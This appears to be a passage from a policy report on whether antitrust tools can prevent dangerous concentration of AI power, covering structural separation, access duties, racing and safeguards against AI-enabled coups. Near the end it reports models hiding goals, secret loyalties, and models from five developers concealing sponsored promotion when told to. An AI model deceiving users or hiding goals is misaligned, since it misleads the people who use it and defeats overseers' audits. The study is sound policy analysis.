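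AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to little more than half by the mid-1990s. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American patents related to telecommunications rose by about a fifth after the break-up, mostly because of companies outside the old Bell System. Long-distance calls also became much cheaper, partly because regulators moved some of the cost of local networks from long-distance calls to a monthly charge on every line. As a result, people who made few long-distance calls gained less or even lost.

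After the breakup, customers also had to deal with two or three companies instead of one. A federal judge, Harold Greene, spent 12 years overseeing the settlement and ruling on the regional companies' many requests for exceptions, so separation was harder to run than its supporters hope. The ban on information services lasted until 1991 and kept the companies with the most lines out of early online services. Congress replaced the settlement with a new law in 1996. Mergers then rejoined most of the pieces, and in 2005 one of the seven regional companies bought AT&T and took its name.

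The break-up kept local and long-distance service separate for about two decades, long enough for new long-distance carriers to become established. The boundary was also easy to draw, because engineers could identify where a local network met a long-distance line.

### Where to divide an AI company

Google has no such obvious boundary. Lawmakers could separate its cloud from Gemini, or Gemini from Android. Separating the cloud from Gemini would give Anthropic a supplier that didn't compete with it, but Google would lose some of the savings from designing chips and models together. Google could sign a long contract for most of its former data centres' capacity and so keep joint control by contract, much as OpenAI does. A separation rule would need to limit such contracts to have much effect.

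Separating Gemini from Android would take less engineering work and would remove Google's reason to hold back other assistants. However, Android's new owner could still sell the default assistant position, and Google could probably pay the most for it.

Britain tried a milder form of separation on its former telephone monopoly, BT. In 2006 BT put its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to serve competitors on the same terms as the rest of BT. The regulator later decided that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's investments, and in 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company within the group. Google's cloud could likewise sell to Google's laboratory on the terms it offers Anthropic. This would preserve more of the savings, but the regulator would again depend on rules that the parent company would have a reason to evade.

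A rule separating compute from models also has to deal with companies that would rather stop renting out chips. If the rule applied only to companies that sell computing to others, Google could escape it by closing its cloud business and keeping every chip for Gemini. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and its cloud business uses about half of that, so roughly an eighth of the world's supply could leave the rental market. This is unlikely, because Google would lose a great deal of revenue, but it is possible. If the rule instead covered everyone who owns a large data centre, Meta couldn't train its models on its own machines. Railways couldn't escape the commodities clause by refusing outside customers, because the law already required them to carry other people's goods. A separation rule for AI would probably need a similar duty to keep serving outside customers.

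## Whether these tools would prevent dangerous concentration

A separation rule without loopholes could stop Google from favouring Gemini on Android, but it wouldn't stop Google from slanting Gemini's answers. Competition law mostly governs how companies treat their competitors. An actor that controls both compute and user interfaces can also steer its users, cut off people who depend on it, keep its strongest models for itself, and carry out a government's orders.

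### Five capacities and four tools

The ratings below are judgements about how far each tool would limit each capacity if officials enforced it competently.

| Capacity | Merger control | Essential-facilities duties | Digital Markets Act duties | Structural separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding rivals | Partly | Partly | Strongly for interfaces, hardly for chips | Strongly |
| Steering users | Hardly | Hardly | Slightly | Slightly |
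| Cutting off dependants | Slightly | Partly | Slightly | Partly |
| Reserving the strongest models | Slightly | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Serving a government's orders | Slightly | Not at all | Not at all | Slightly |

All four tools help stop companies from excluding rivals. Merger control helped stop Nvidia from buying Arm, but authorities have nothing to review when a company builds both layers itself. Essential-facilities duties can reopen an interface such as WhatsApp, at least in Europe, but they rarely apply to chips because no company dominates compute. The DMA opens interfaces without requiring proof of harm, but it has no rule for rationing scarce chips. Separation removes the motive to exclude rivals if it also covers long contracts and minority stakes.

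None of the four tools does much about steering. A merger authority could stop a company from buying a second interface, but the company could still mislead people through the one it already has. A duty to admit other assistants would let users switch, but they would leave only if they noticed the slant. The DMA forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above competitors' on the services it covers, which prevents some commercial steering but not a slanted account of an election. Separating Gemini from Android would restore an outside supplier that could object to misuse by Android's owner, but Google could still slant Gemini itself.

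These tools give customers who depend on a model uneven protection from a sudden cut-off. Merger control can at most preserve other suppliers. Essential-facilities duties helped the assistants that Meta expelled from WhatsApp, but a bank that has built its fraud checks on Claude doesn't compete with Anthropic, so it would have a much weaker claim. The DMA makes it easier to switch away from some services, but the types of service it lists don't include AI models. Separation removes the incentive to cut off a competitor, but an independent developer could still close an account for other reasons.

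A merger authority that keeps the leading developers separate can make it harder for any of them to reserve a powerful model, since a developer cannot reserve an ability that a competitor sells. Essential-facilities duties would probably not force a developer to share a model that it built for its own use and never sold. The DMA decision on Android requires Google to share the small models preinstalled on phones, but not its strongest ones. Separating control of compute from control of user interfaces would change little, because Anthropic reserved Mythos Preview without owning a phone operating system or much hardware.

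Competition law offers the least protection against governments. Merger control and separation help slightly because censorship is harder when more independent companies have to comply, but the power to approve mergers also gives officials leverage over companies. The DMA regulates gatekeepers and doesn't restrict the governments that give them orders. Essential-facilities duties give a company no ground for refusing a government order, and they wouldn't have kept Fable 5 available in June.

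### Harm without an excluded rival

Suppose access duties worked perfectly, and five assistants with equal market shares competed on every phone. Suppose also that each owner independently had a 20 percent chance of secretly slanting its assistant's advice about an election. On average, a fifth of users would get slanted advice, the same as if one company with a 20 percent chance of doing so served everybody.

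What competition changes is the chance that slanted advice reaches everyone at once. With one company it is 20 percent, and with five it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03 percent

That is a large benefit, because voters with honest assistants might outvote or correct the others. But there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of the five companies is cheating, and its users have no more protection than a monopolist's would. Competition could also raise a company's 20 percent chance of cheating if it were struggling and needed the commissions. The benefit also shrinks if one government can give orders to all five owners.

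A company can also use AI internally without excluding anyone. It might use an unreleased model to plan its lobbying or to find flaws in other organisations' software. A duty to supply can't help outsiders who don't know the model exists.

### When safety is a good reason to refuse

Access duties could also give more people dangerous abilities. This is a serious objection to forcing a developer to share a model that can break into other people's computers. The objection is weaker for chips, because a cloud company could still check who its customers are and what they are training. It is weaker still for most interface features, since letting people open an assistant with a button doesn't make it better at hacking. However, an assistant that can operate other apps does need security checks.

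*The Inference Bottleneck* sets three conditions for a legitimate restricted release. The developer must publish its reason for the restriction in advance. It must give access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and regulators should scrutinize the release more closely if the developer excludes competitors for commercial reasons. It must also publish the technical conditions under which it will release the model more widely, and review them periodically. Besanson would presume that a restriction meeting all three conditions is lawful.

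Besanson judged that Project Glasswing passed. It had a stated purpose, and Anthropic had committed to a broader release once it had adequate safeguards. The evidence on the choice of partners is thinner. Besanson points out that Anthropic included Google and Microsoft, which the paper calls direct competitors, although elsewhere it describes Microsoft as having no foundation model of its own. Including some competitors doesn't show that Anthropic included everyone with a comparable need, and the first group left out most software makers.

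The paper's appendix compares the damage that a restriction prevents with what it costs the market. In simplified form, a restriction is worthwhile when

E × G > C

Suppose the expected damage from an open release (E) is $10 billion, the fraction of it that the restriction prevents (G) is 60 percent, and the loss to excluded customers and to competition (C) is $2 billion. The restriction prevents $6 billion of damage and is well worth its cost. Once other developers sell similar models, attackers can use those instead, and G might fall to 10 percent. The restriction would then prevent only $1 billion of damage and would no longer be justified. The third condition matters because a sound safety reason can become a pretext within months.

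A pretext is easier to recognise when a narrower rule would meet the same concern, as a general message limit would have on WhatsApp. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 are a mixed case. Fear of foreign adversaries may justify refusing help with chip design, but a term that forbids every customer to build a competing AI system also protects Anthropic from competition by customers who pose no such threat. Besanson's conditions would force companies to explain such rules, but someone independent would still have to check the explanations.

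Developers may also want to decide together how to handle a dangerous ability. Article 101 of the European treaty that bans abuse of dominance also forbids agreements that restrict competition. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined 14 forms of safety cooperation under that article. The least demanding include exchanging information and setting common standards. The most demanding is an "Assist Clause", under which a developer would stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building advanced AI, and help it instead.

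Hua and Belfield conclude that careful drafting should keep such cooperation from raising serious legal problems. Companies can design an agreement so that it doesn't restrict competition, or show that its benefits qualify it for an exemption. By that reasoning, sharing test results about a model's hacking abilities should be fairly safe legally, while a joint list of customers to refuse would be much harder to defend. Hua and Belfield deliberately leave open whether competition law does AI safety more good than harm.

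### Does competition make developers less careful?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Their testimony deserves weight because they work under this pressure, although they can't easily know how they would behave without it.

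Measurements of speed are less helpful. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, which a monopolist would have too.

Anthropic then did slow down somewhat. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and the security of its weights (the files that contain the trained model). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects.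 According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Investors evidently didn't panic, though one day's trading can have many causes.

Amodei explains such choices as a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible benefit of competition, and a monopolist would feel less pressure to adopt good practices, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company.

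It is also unclear how much the delay will achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and was due to work on something else anyway, which outsiders can't yet rule out.

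Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that the practice would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic keeps it up. The two estimates are close partly because both come from the same model of AI progress. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) dismisses the promise as hopelessly inadequate.

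The size of the delay is some evidence of competitive pressure. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Given this competition, Anthropic had room for modest caution, but probably not for a year's pause.

Developers could accept longer delays if they all slowed down together, but competition law makes such coordination risky. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. The plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging"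 (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The administration's suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could also protect the leaders from newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance on what is lawful. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that public safety justified their ban on competitive bidding.

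A law that limits every developer's speed would avoid the problem, because competitors wouldn't need to agree on anything. Amodei proposes one with a 60- to 90-day waiting period for new models. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Lifland argues that a slowdown long enough to make the risks very small would probably need an international agreement.

The racing argument therefore supports rules on speed more than it supports tolerating concentration. A monopolist could be careful, but nobody could count on it, and Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups suggests that a single leading project is especially dangerous. Also, not all access duties intensify the race. Guaranteeing chips to start-ups might create new frontier developers, but opening Android to Claude would not.

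### Slow cases and fast models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, released Fable 5 in June, and followed it with Fable 5.1 and 5.2 by November, a pace of roughly one new top model every two and a half months. The last column below shows how many models Anthropic would release at that pace during each of the earlier cases.

| Case | Counted from | Binding order | Time | New models |
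|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 | Release, 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days | 0 |
| WhatsApp, interim order | Ban, October 2025 | June 2026 | Under 8 months | 3 |
| Android features under the DMA | Start of the duty, March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | 11 |
| Android Auto | Refusal, late 2018 | April 2021 | About 2½ years | 12 |
| Android contracts | First complaint, March 2013 | July 2018 | Over 5 years | 26 |
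| AT&T break-up | Government's lawsuit, November 1974 | August 1982 | Nearly 8 years | 37 |
| Google's paid search defaults | Refusal to Apple, 2009 | 2025 | About 16 years | 77 |

Appeals prolong some of these cases, and Google has until August 2027 to open most of the Android features. Besanson estimates that ordinary antitrust enforcement takes 5 to 10 years, which is consistent with the Android contracts case and the AT&T break-up.

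How much slow litigation matters depends on what the case is about. Google and Apple have controlled smartphone software for nearly two decades, so an order that takes five years can still open a dominant interface. A lead in models may last only 6 to 12 months, so a court would usually decide after it had ended. Compute falls in between, because data centres last for years but a start-up without chips may fail within a year. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, it will also advance further during each year of litigation than it did the year before.

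Interim measures and duties set in advance narrow the gap, as the WhatsApp case shows. But the fastest order in the table also shows the risk of acting quickly. The American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). The order did not explain the security concern, and customers had no appeal. Competition cases are slow partly because the accused company can see the evidence and answer it. An authority that could act in three days without such safeguards would itself have considerable unaccountable power.

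### Safeguards aimed at power itself

Some safeguards restrict what powerful actors can do with AI, whether or not their actions harm a competitor. Forethought recommends several of these to make coups harder, and most would also help prevent less extreme abuses.

Audits for secret loyalties are meant to detect hidden steering and systems that secretly serve one person. An auditor would examine the model, its training data and its training code. Forethought also wants developers to report how they use their compute, which could reveal an executive who diverted chips to a private project. Researchers have shown that a model can hide a goal until it gets a chance to act on it, but they have less evidence that auditors could find a well-hidden loyalty in a frontier model.

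Access is improving. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed suggests that outsiders can learn important things this way, though measuring progress is easier than finding something an executive wants to hide. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would partly answer this objection if the law had real penalties.

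Public rules on model behaviour also address steering, as well as illegal orders from officials. A developer can publish a specification that requires its models to obey the law, refuse to help with a coup and refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models. Users and journalists can then judge the models against it. The Grok case gives some support for publishing instructions, because xAI began doing so after users caught a political change. But publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. In the bookshop experiment, models from five developers hid their promotion of sponsored books when researchers told them to. Forethought therefore recommends that several independent groups try to make models break their rules.

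Governments can protect themselves from a sudden cut-off, or from one supplier's secret loyalty, by buying AI from several companies. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the availability of other suppliers made it possible for the department to order Claude's removal within 180 days, but it also made Anthropic's refusal to supply AI for surveillance and autonomous warfare less effective. Buying from several suppliers protects a state from a company better than it protects the public from the state. It also works less well if all the suppliers rent computing power from the same cloud provider.

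Publicly owned compute would mainly help start-ups, university researchers and others whom the big cloud companies exclude, and it could give auditors the chips to test models independently. Its size would limit its influence over the strongest models. A public data centre with 100,000 H100 equivalents would have had half a percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic alone used 12 times that amount. A centre large enough to compete with the leaders would give the government running it more power over AI, and Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

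Limits on officials' use of AI most directly address the orders a government might give. Forethought proposes that government AI shouldn't serve partisan interests, and that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Anthropic could set limits only by contract, with no technical way to enforce them. A statute would apply to every supplier, and a court could enforce it even if every company was willing to comply with an illegal order.

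The evidence for such limits comes mostly from the history of constitutional government, where they have sometimes held and sometimes failed. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while seizing power. It expects safeguards that no one person controls, such as legislative oversight or terms of service built into the software, to be the hardest to remove.
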